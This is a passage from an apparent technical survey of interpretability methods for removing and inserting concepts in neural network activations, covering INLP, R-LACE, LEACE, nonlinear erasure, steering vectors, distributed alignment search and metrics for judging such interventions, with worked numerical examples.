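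INLP can need many rounds to remove even a simple concept, so a large number of rounds doesn't show that gender occupies dozens of directions in these vectors. The best direction for reading a concept isn't necessarily the best one to delete. In the earlier example, one unit outputs *c* + *n* (passenger car plus brightness) and another outputs only *n*, so the best classifier subtracts the second from the first. Projecting out that direction leaves both units with *n* + *c*/2, so the second unit now carries half of the concept. A second round then deletes everything, including the brightness. Projecting out only the first unit, where the group means differ, would have removed the passenger car in one step and kept the brightness in the second unit.

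*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection to remove the difference between the group means from word vectors. This kept linear classifiers from recovering the concept about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) did, and it changed the similarities between words less.

### R-LACE

Another way to avoid deleting too much is to fix the number of directions in advance and search for the ones whose loss hurts a classifier most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between a classifier with weights *θ* and a projection *P* that deletes *k* directions:

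min over *θ*, max over *P* of Σ loss(*y*, *θ · Px*)

Here *x* is an activation vector and *y* is its concept label. Training adjusts the classifier to minimize its total loss and the projection to maximize that loss. INLP instead finds the best classifier for the current activations and deletes its direction, regardless of how well the next classifier will do.

The game is hard to solve directly because a mixture of two projections usually isn't a projection. For example, deleting either one of two coordinates is a projection, but the average of the two deletions halves both coordinates, which is not a projection. The method, called R-LACE, therefore allows such mixtures during the search. It alternates between small steps that improve the classifier and small steps that change the matrix to make the classifier worse, bringing the matrix back into the set of allowed mixtures after each change.

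On the GloVe vectors, deleting one direction with R-LACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50 percent, while the classifier was still above chance after INLP had deleted 20. Ravfogel and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. Before the removal, accuracy was 99.3 percent for gender and 79.1 percent for profession. Deleting one direction with R-LACE lowered gender accuracy to 52.5 percent and left profession accuracy at 78.9 percent. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to remove gender to a similar degree, and profession accuracy dropped to 71.9 percent.

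They also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of face photographs, where the effect is visible. Removing "glasses" put something resembling sunglasses on every face. As intended, a linear classifier could no longer separate people who had worn glasses from those who hadn't, but the pictures did not look like faces without glasses. Removal makes the positive and negative examples alike without guaranteeing that they will all look like negative ones.

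### LEACE

R-LACE has to search for its projection. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula instead, based on an exact condition for when linear classifiers fail.

Let *Z* be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *p* be the share of pictures that have it. The covariance between a unit's activation *hᵢ* and the concept is then

Cov(*hᵢ*, *Z*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean of *hᵢ* with the concept − mean of *hᵢ* without it)

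So the covariance is zero for every unit exactly when the positive and negative examples have the same mean activation vector. Any linear score *w · h* + *b* then has the same average in both groups. For a convex loss, such as logistic loss, the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Giving every picture that average score would therefore do at least as well, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess.

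The converse also holds. At the best constant guess, where the classifier's weights are zero, the slope of the average logistic loss with respect to those weights is −Cov(*h*, *Z*). If the covariance isn't zero, small weights in its direction lower the loss below that of the constant guess. Linear classifiers therefore fail to beat the best constant guess exactly when the activations have zero covariance with the concept. The paper calls this linear guardedness.

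"Beat" here refers to loss, and accuracy can behave differently. For example, a unit might output 0 on every negative example, and on positive examples output 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a logistic probe learns nothing. Yet the rule "positive if below −0.5" classifies 87.5 percent of a balanced set correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which can also stay above chance when the means are equal.

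Many changes to the activations would bring the covariance to zero, and LEACE is the smallest one in mean squared distance among linear maps with an added constant. For a yes-or-no concept it has a simple derivation. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which we assume is invertible, and let *c* = Cov(*h*, *Z*). The best least-squares predictor of the concept has weights *β* = Σ⁻¹*c*. Call its output *s* = *β · h*. Any weighted sum *u · h* has the same covariance with *s* as with the concept, because *u*ᵀΣ*β* = *u*ᵀ*c*. So making the activations uncorrelated with the concept is the same as making them uncorrelated with *s*. The smallest change that does this is to predict each unit from *s* by linear regression and subtract the prediction. With *μ* as the mean activation vector, this gives

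*h′* = *h* − *c* (*β* · (*h* − *μ*)) / (*β · c*)

LEACE measures the concept along *β*, the best direction for predicting it, and subtracts along *c*, the direction in which the group means differ. The paper's general formula expresses this as rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction, projecting them, and then undoing the rescaling.

For example, suppose two centred activations *x₁* and *x₂* have covariance matrix [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], and their covariances with the concept are *c* = (0.4, 0.2). The best linear predictor of the concept has weights *β* = (0.4, 0), because 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The weight on *x₂* is zero because *x₂* adds no linear information about the concept beyond what *x₁* provides. But deleting *x₁* is not enough to remove the concept, because *x₂* still has a covariance of 0.2 with it.

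LEACE predicts both activations from *x₁* and subtracts the predictions, which gives (0, *x₂* − 0.5*x₁*). The covariance of the second coordinate with the concept becomes 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, and the mean squared change is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Projecting along the difference in means also brings the covariance to zero, but with a mean squared change of 1.4. INLP with a least-squares classifier would delete *x₁*, then *x₂*, for a mean squared change of 2. In the brightness example, LEACE removes *c* from the first unit and leaves *n* in both, apart from a constant, as desired.

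LEACE removes at most one dimension from the activations for a yes-or-no concept. In the *LEACE* paper's experiment with BERT, the concept was part of speech, which had 18 categories, and LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech from what remained.

Reading along one direction and subtracting along another can make vectors longer. In the two-coordinate example, (2, −2) becomes (0, −3), so its length grows from 2.83 to 3. In the paper's experiments, applying LEACE at every layer of some models made vectors grow until the calculation failed. The solution was to blend LEACE with an ordinary perpendicular projection that also removes the covariance, using just enough of the projection to stop the total variance from growing. Any blend of the two still leaves zero covariance.

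### Preserving other concepts

The smallest change that removes a concept can harm other concepts more than a larger change would. Suppose the two activations above also have covariances of (0.3, 0.3) with "has a reinforced car". LEACE reduces these to (0, 0.15). In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) also require the covariance with a chosen second label to stay the same. Their method, SPLICE (later papers write SPLINCE), makes the smallest change that satisfies both conditions. Here it returns 2*x₂* − *x₁* in both coordinates, which has zero covariance with passenger cars and keeps the covariance of 0.3 with reinforced cars. The mean squared change is 5, four times that of LEACE.

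Holstege and colleagues also prove that all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if one then trains a new linear classifier without penalising large weights. The choice of projection matters in intervention experiments because they leave the later layers unchanged.

SPLICE could defeat the purpose of such an experiment if we protected the wrong label. To find out whether the type A answer depends on passenger cars, we have to let the removal weaken the signal for type A. Protecting the covariance with "type A" would preserve part of the effect we want to measure. It seems safer to protect a different concept, such as "has a reinforced car".

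### What a linear guarantee leaves open

A guarantee against linear classifiers is not enough when the rest of the network is nonlinear, as it usually is. Suppose a unit's output *h* is −1 or +1, equally often, when the concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. The mean is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing. But the next layer can recover the concept if one unit computes max(0, *h*) and another computes max(0, −*h*), because their sum is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

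Real representations also keep such traces. A small neural network still recovered gender from the GloVe vectors with 85 percent accuracy after INLP and over 90 percent after R-LACE. A kernel support vector machine, which is also nonlinear, was at chance after INLP but above 90 percent after R-LACE. So information can remain even when one nonlinear classifier fails to recover it.

A concept can also remain linearly readable within part of the data. In the example with outputs of −1 and +1, the +1 might occur only in type A trains and the −1 only in the others. A linear classifier trained only on type A trains could read the concept perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guardedness over the whole dataset from guardedness within each class. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that gender might be hidden across all biographies but still readable among those of nurses.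 To counter this, they trained each round's INLP classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

Later layers may also rebuild a concept from information that the removal didn't touch. For example, removing "plural" from a language model's activations at a verb leaves it in the activations at the noun, and an attention head can copy it back. *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which removes the concept at every layer. Each removal changes the activations that reach the next layer, so a removal calculated from the original network's activations may not work on the edited ones. The procedure therefore starts at the first layer and calculates each later removal from activations that the earlier removals have already changed.

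The paper scrubbed part of speech from several language models in this way. In LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with a perpendicular projection. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE and the perpendicular projection both make part of speech linearly unreadable, so that cannot explain the difference between their results. A study that used only the perpendicular projection would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech, and even the LEACE figure may be somewhat too high.

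Incomplete removal of a concept can be mistaken for the network rebuilding it. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a project page, describes an experiment on drawings that vary in layout, shape and stroke. After INLP removed one direction, probes for the target concept did worse, but the network still classified the drawings well. The page attributes this to redundant pathways. A simpler possible explanation for shape and layout is that deleting one direction left the concept linearly readable. Each of these concepts has three values, and making three group means equal can require deleting two directions. The page also reports that R-LACE worked better and that the concepts needed more than one direction.

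### Removing nonlinear traces

Full removal would make the activations statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier could detect it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the minimax game behind R-LACE to the nonlinear case. Such kernel methods first transform the activations with a fixed nonlinear function, then remove the concept linearly from the result. For the unit that outputs −1, 0 or +1, adding the square of the activation would make the concept linearly detectable, and therefore removable. But Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the transformed activations. A classifier that applies a further nonlinear function may still detect the concept.

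Obliviator minimises a measure of dependence called HSIC. Roughly, HSIC adds up the squared covariances between the concept and a very large family of smooth functions of the activations. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the activations and the concept are independent. Obliviator trains an encoder to lower this measure while keeping the encoder's output strongly dependent on a task label and on the original activations. It then rearranges the output so that the remaining useful information is easier to preserve, and repeats both steps. This shows how much useful information is lost as more of the concept is erased.

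IGBP, from *Shielded Representations* (2023), trains a neural network as a probe for the concept, moves each activation vector toward the boundary where the probe is undecided, then repeats with a new probe. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) looks for a projection that makes the distributions of positive and negative examples of the concept match. The concept becomes harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions, and at low rank, probe accuracy falls nearly to chance.

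Following a probe's gradient can produce activations that no natural input would. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) limits this by comparing each vector with similar vectors from natural inputs. It finds the main directions in which these neighbours vary and keeps only the part of the probe's gradient along them. It also limits the step to a fraction of the typical distance to the neighbours, and retrains the probe every eight rounds. A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences between the two groups' covariances.

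They compared the methods on activations from the middle layers of 13 language models, using three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). After each removal, they trained a new nonlinear probe for the concept. They also measured how much the removal reduced a probe's accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender. The table shows how far the new probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common label, when the removal could lower accuracy on the control concept by at most 1 or 5 percentage points.

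| Method | Excess accuracy, control loss up to 1 point | Excess accuracy, control loss up to 5 points | Settings at chance, control loss up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions | 5.7 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |

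The last row is the best evidence that staying close to natural activations helps. Obliviator's figures are less certain because, in another comparison in the paper, it stays within the limits in only 13 to 19 of the 39 settings, and in those it leaves nothing to recover. LEACE does badly here because the probes are nonlinear and its guarantee does not cover them.

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured both erasure and damage with probes, which cannot guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable or that other concepts are intact. They also point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activations, in which case one cannot put it back into the network to see how the behaviour changes.

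Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns each activation vector into a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from the code and the concept label. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and dependence between the code and the concept. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, no classifier can read the concept from the code, and the code keeps as much other information as possible. Training isn't guaranteed to reach either condition. The rebuilt vectors have the same dimensions as the original activations, so they can be put back into the network even when the codes can't. If the decoder uses the same concept label for every vector, the rebuilt vectors are independent of the concept whenever the codes are.

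The proof also assumes that everything else in the activations is independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised, and report from a simulation that small violations do little harm. With larger violations, it is impossible to erase the concept fully and preserve everything else. In the train data, for example, a train with a passenger car is more likely to be a war train. If "war train" remains perfectly readable, the activations still contain some information about passenger cars, and removing that information would damage "war train".

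## How is a concept inserted into a network's activations?

Inserting a concept avoids the main difficulty of removing one, which is the lack of a neutral value to put in its place. To insert a passenger car, for example, researchers can run the network on pictures that contain one and record the activations. Insertion methods differ in how they find such an activation and in how much of the original activation they keep.

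### Setting concept neurons to typical values

The most direct recipe comes from de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite:

1. Find the concept neurons, the units that best separate positive from negative examples.
2. Calculate each concept neuron's median activation over the positive examples, and its median over the negative ones.
3. Run the network on a new picture. To insert the concept, replace each concept neuron's output with its positive median. To insert the concept's absence, use the negative median.

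The unit described earlier outputs 7 when a picture contains a passenger car and 5 when it doesn't. Inserting the concept sets the output to 7 for every picture, and inserting its absence sets it to 5.

Using the mode (the most common value) instead of the median makes little difference if the neurons are well chosen. With neurons selected by the overlap score, the network's answers followed the rules in 98.0 percent of test cases with medians and 97.3 percent with modes. Changing too few neurons often leaves the answer the same, because the remaining concept neurons keep their original values, while changing too many overwrites neurons that respond to something else.

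Clamping also erases any other information in the chosen units. If a concept neuron's activation depends partly on where the passenger car is, that information disappears.

### Adding a direction

Adding a multiple of a concept direction keeps these differences between pictures:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

*v* is the direction, often the difference of means, and *α* is the strength. If *v* is the difference of means and isn't rescaled, *α* = 1 moves the average negative example onto the average positive one. Individual examples may end up elsewhere because they all get the same shift. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found across 36 datasets that this method worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along *v*. If the groups overlap or vary widely, a fixed shift will be too small for some examples and too large for others.

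In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) has its own activation vector, so the experimenter must also choose which positions to change. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common methods. Activation addition subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt and adds the difference at one position. Contrastive activation addition averages these differences over many pairs of prompts and adds the average at every position while the model generates text.

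A strength that works in one layer may be negligible or overwhelming in another, because activation vectors differ in length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the current vector's length. At a strength of 0.2, the method adds a vector of length 10 to an activation vector of length 50.

Researchers usually choose the strength and layer by trial. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at layers suggested by earlier work. It keeps the setting that produces the most of the desired trait with an average coherence score of at least 75, then refines the strength in steps of 0.1. *Steering Awareness* (2025) chooses the location in advance and adds the vector at the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the model.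 *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varies the layer that supplies the direction separately from the layer that receives it, and reports the best result over all settings. This best result shows what a direction can do under favourable conditions, but researchers need to confirm it on inputs they didn't use in the search.

### Crossing a probe's boundary

A probe can determine how far to shift each picture's activations to insert a concept. Suppose the probe has weights *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and bias −1, and the activation vector is *h* = (0, 0.5). The score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.6, so the probe predicts that the concept is absent.

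Because *w* has length 1, adding *tw* raises the score by *t*. Adding 0.6*w* would move the vector to the boundary. Adding 1.2*w* = (0.72, 0.96) gives (0.72, 1.46), with a score of 0.432 + 1.168 − 1 = +0.6. The new vector is as far from the boundary as the old one, but on the other side, and its component perpendicular to *w* is unchanged.

AlterRep, the method that Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced, does this along several directions at once. It takes eight perpendicular directions *wᵢ* from INLP and splits the activation vector into its components along them and a remainder *r*. It then puts every component on the same side:

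*h*⁺ = *r* + *α* Σ |*wᵢ · h*| *wᵢ*

*h*⁻ = *r* − *α* Σ |*wᵢ · h*| *wᵢ*

The first vector encodes the concept's presence and the second its absence. With *α* = 1, components on the wrong side flip to the other side and the rest stay unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues used *α* = 4, which also makes every component four times as long.

These formulas have no bias term, so they treat every boundary as passing through the origin. In the worked example, *w · h* = 0.4 is positive, so AlterRep with *α* = 1 would leave *h* unchanged even though the probe classifies the concept as absent. With *α* = 4, the component grows from 0.4 to 1.6, which happens to add the same 1.2*w*.

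*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a formula that allows the boundary to be at any value *m* along the concept's direction. When a token's component *ρ* along that direction is below *m*, the method adds 2*α*(*m* − *ρ*) to it, and otherwise adds nothing. For example, if *m* = 1, *ρ* = 0.4 and *α* = 1, it adds 1.2. For a concept with a range of values, such as a robot's progress on its task, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) shifts the activation along the probe's weights until the probe outputs approximately the desired value.

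Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT follows a rule of grammar. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT follows this rule, inserting the concept "inside the clause" at the missing verb should shift its prediction from "is" toward "are". The researchers trained the probes on sentences with only past-tense verbs so that the probes' directions would be unlikely to encode whether a word is singular or plural, which could have changed the verb directly.

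### Following a probe's gradient

A nonlinear probe may have a curved boundary, and then no single direction leads across it from everywhere. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, let the probe's gradient choose the way:

1. Start from the network's own activation vector and freeze the probe.
2. Calculate the probe's loss as if the desired label were correct.
3. Change the activation vector slightly to lower that loss.
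4. Repeat until the loss has stopped improving for 5,000 consecutive steps, then pass the result to the later layers.

This is like training a probe, except that the activations change and the probe's weights stay fixed. With a linear probe, plain gradient descent moves the activations along *w*, so the method differs from adding a multiple of *w* only when the probe is nonlinear.

Tucker and colleagues chose ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". "Was" fits if the dog's fall is a separate statement, and "were" fits if the woman saw both of them. They edited the activations toward each structure and checked whether the language model's preferred verb changed accordingly. If only the probe's output changes, the probe may be computing the sentence structure itself rather than detecting information that the model uses.

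The edit may also have exploited a quirk of the probe, just as small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) limit how far any number in the vector can move. They tested such edits in BERT on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, using separate probes to measure how much this concept and another one changed. Gradient edits did better than AlterRep in the first nine layers and worse in the last three. In the final layer, AlterRep worked best at *α* = 0.1, which suggests that a strength of 4 is sometimes far more than necessary.

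In the train network, medians worked better than values calculated to make a probe detect the concept. With neurons selected by the overlap score, medians gave the expected answer in 98.0 percent of cases, compared with 89.7 percent for the probe-derived values.

### Exchanging activations between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's activations on one input with its activations on another. For example, an experimenter can run the network on a base picture without a passenger car and a source picture with one, then copy part of the source's activations into the base run. Unlike in resample ablation, the experimenter chooses the source, and so can use a simple causal model to predict what the network's answer should become.

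The copied part must contain the concept and nothing else that affects the answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that single units may not meet this condition even in a tiny network. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. The values of its two hidden units are the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit depends on both inputs. The network answers "true" when the sum of the two values is above 1.8.

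The hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input (1, 1). Copying the first input from source to base should make the answer "true". Copying the first hidden unit doesn't do this, because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. It gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer remains "false".

The solution is to rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, exchange the first coordinate, and rotate the result forward again. The hidden units become (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88, and the network answers "true". When the concept lies along one direction *v* of length 1, the exchange is

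*h′* = *h*(base) + (*v · h*(source) − *v · h*(base)) *v*

In a real network, nobody knows the rotation beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. For many pairs of inputs, DAS makes the exchange in the network and compares the network's answer with the one the causal model predicts. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

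Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the best setting, exchanging two learned subspaces, one for each pair's equality, produced the predicted answer every time. When a search chose groups of whole units to exchange instead, the best result was 60 percent. The subspace for the first pair did not split into one part for each object, which suggests that the network had computed whether the two objects matched.

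In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS also found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another. But that subspace could be split almost perfectly into two parts, each representing the identity of one of the words. Swapping the subspace's values between inputs changed the answer as expected, even though the network had not yet computed the entailment relation there.

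DAS optimises the same behaviour it measures, so a powerful enough search might create an effect. Geiger and colleagues checked this on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not make small networks follow the causal model, but its success rose once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. The number of dimensions to exchange therefore matters. DAS needs this number in advance, while Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it along with the rotation. As with resampling, the combined activations may be ones that no picture produces.

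### Why the best direction for reading can be poor for writing

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a simple example in which two units always have the same activation, but the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first unit predicts the output perfectly, but adding to that unit's activation doesn't change the output.

A probe can also give weight to units that only help it cancel noise, as in the earlier brightness example. Adding that probe's direction would raise the unit that responds to passenger cars, but it would also lower the unit that responds only to brightness, even though a passenger car's presence doesn't lower it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the probe's weights a filter and the difference of means a pattern. They compared both with the true concept direction, using pairs of pictures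 with and without an added concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. The pattern was closer to the true direction across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, although the filter separated the examples better.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how extreme the mismatch can become. They describe the activations by their principal directions, along which the activations are uncorrelated. A least-squares probe then gives each direction the weight

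weight = covariance with the concept / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the concept, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction, where the activations hardly vary. With *λ*/*n* = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

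They tested this in Llama-2-7B with people's birth years, swapping the activations' component along one direction between two names and checking whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's. The squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with the best penalised probe and 6.4 with DAS. Yet the unpenalised probe predicted the birth year best, at least on the data used to fit it. Noise in a limited sample isn't the only cause, because the same thing happened in a small transformer whose data included every possible sequence up to length eight. In that transformer, the unpenalised probe's directions were almost perpendicular to those from DAS.

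Increasing the penalty helped only up to a point. With a very large penalty, the probe's direction approaches that of the covariance between the activations and the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the direction of the difference of means. So the difference of means is a reasonable starting point for insertion, but not always the best direction.

Adding a difference of means can even have the wrong effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 on, but adding the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Another detection direction, built from the output weights of cautious and confident opening words, reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent. It lay about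 83 degrees from the direction that promotes refusal. But for a choice between two output formats, one direction both detected and controlled the behaviour.

The angle between the two directions does not show that either is wrong, though, because an invented name and a refusal are different things. Whether a name is invented may have little effect on whether the model refuses. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle does not predict how easily one can steer a behaviour.

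*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) studied single coordinates of the residual stream instead of directions. The coordinates that best detected a concept were almost unrelated to those that best produced it, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. Flipping the signs of the detecting coordinates suppressed the concept, but pushing them toward their expected signs did not induce it. The producing coordinates were identified from the output weights of the concept's words, so this comparison may partly reflect the difference between representing a concept and outputting its words.

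*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the reverse mismatch. Adding vectors to make a language model perform a task often worked even when decoding with the model's own output weights did not recover the correct answer at any layer. A trained probe might still have recovered it.

### Where inserted activations should lie

Adding a direction assumes that the path from one value of a concept to another is straight. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages, then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve or along a straight line between two days.

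If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The midpoint of the curve would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. As the activation moved along the curve, the probability of the model's answers shifted steadily from each day to the next, but along the line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

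They also added up how far the answers strayed from the model's natural ones along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the line. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the curve reduced the total by a factor of 2.8. When they searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers, the path they found was closer to the curve than the straight line was. A network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley behaved similarly. Along the straight path, the car was blurred or ambiguous before jumping to the endpoint, while along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill.

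Both paths end at the same average activation, so the advantage comes from the values between the endpoints. This matters for ages and positions, or for adding a concept at partial strength, but less for a concept such as "has a passenger car", which has only two values and so no curve to fit between them.

A typical activation can also fail when a concept occupies many vectors at once. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, studied a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which represents a picture as 576 patches with an activation vector for each. The experiment replaced the vectors for the patches covering one object, such as a truck, and checked whether the model's caption named a different object, such as a giraffe. The substitutes kept different statistics of a real example of the new object:

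| Substitute vectors | Captions naming the new object |
|---|---|
| The average vector, repeated in every patch | 6.7% |
| The real values, with each coordinate shuffled separately across patches | 20.0% |
| Random vectors with the real object's mean and covariance | 52.7% |
| The real object's vectors | 50.0% |

The covariance describes how the coordinates vary together from patch to patch. Shuffling keeps every coordinate's values but destroys these relationships. The random vectors contain no real activations, yet they worked about as well as the real object. In a further test, inserting an object's mean with unstructured noise succeeded in 13.3 percent of pictures. The success rate was 36.0 percent with a covariance shared by all objects and 60.0 percent with the object's own covariance. Adding the best single direction to the patches succeeded in 32.0 percent.

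Removing an object was easier than inserting one. Repeating the average vector of the new object removed the old one from 44.0 percent of captions but rarely inserted the new one. Many changes can disrupt an object's representation, but insertion has to produce something that the language model recognises. Medians may work in the train network because most of its concept neurons are in fully connected layers, where each unit has one value per picture and there is no variation between patches to reproduce.

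## How can one tell whether an intervention changed the concept and nothing else?

Researchers cannot tell from the network's answer alone whether an intervention worked as intended. A removal may leave a second copy of the concept in place, and an insertion may alter several concepts at once and still produce the expected answer. So researchers also examine the edited activations and compare each edit with similar edits unrelated to the concept.

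### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues score an intervention on completeness, which is how fully it changes the representation of the target concept, and selectivity, which is how little it changes the representation of other concepts. They measure both by applying validation probes to the activations before and after the intervention. They train these probes on different data from the probes that guide the intervention.

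When an intervention switches a concept to a new value, its completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to that value. After a perfect removal, the probe should give each of the concept's *k* values the same probability. Let *δ* be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Then

completeness of a removal = 1 − *δ* × *k*/(*k* − 1)

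selectivity = 1 − *δ*/*m*

For completeness, *δ* is the distance between the probe's output and equal probabilities. For selectivity, it is the distance between a probe's outputs for another concept before and after the edit, and *m* is the largest value *δ* could take. Suppose we remove "has a passenger car" and the probe still gives a 70 percent probability that there is one. The distance is 0.2, so completeness is 0.6. If the probability of a reinforced car falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is again 0.2, *m* is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), which is 0.67 here. It is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing cannot score well just by being perfectly selective.

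Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, which determines the verb's form. The other concept was whether the noun just before the gap ("keys") is singular or plural. They trained the validation probes on sentences in which the two were independent, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other. The table gives each method's scores in the last layer, at the intervention strength where it was most reliable. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are three ways of following a probe's gradient.

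| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | switches the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | switches the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

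The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.46 must come from what each method does with them. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal produces states with no natural counterpart. No English sentence has a subject whose number is missing, so the validation probes' training data contained no such states. These results come from a single task with two concepts on BERT, a model from 2018, so the ranking may not hold for current language models.

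A removal can get a low completeness score even when the concept is no longer readable. If every edited vector makes the validation probe 95 percent sure of "singular", whatever the sentence, the probe can no longer tell singular from plural, but completeness is only 0.1. The score can also be high when the concept is still readable, because the edit may have deleted only the direction that the validation probe relied on. That probe would then be undecided about every vector, but a new probe could find the concept elsewhere.

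### The refit test

Training a new probe on the edited activations tests whether the concept was removed. If the new probe predicts the concept about as well as the old one did before the edit, the removal failed, even if the network's answers changed. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) applies this test to small networks that keep track of a running quantity. In the parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open. A third task involves combining permutations.

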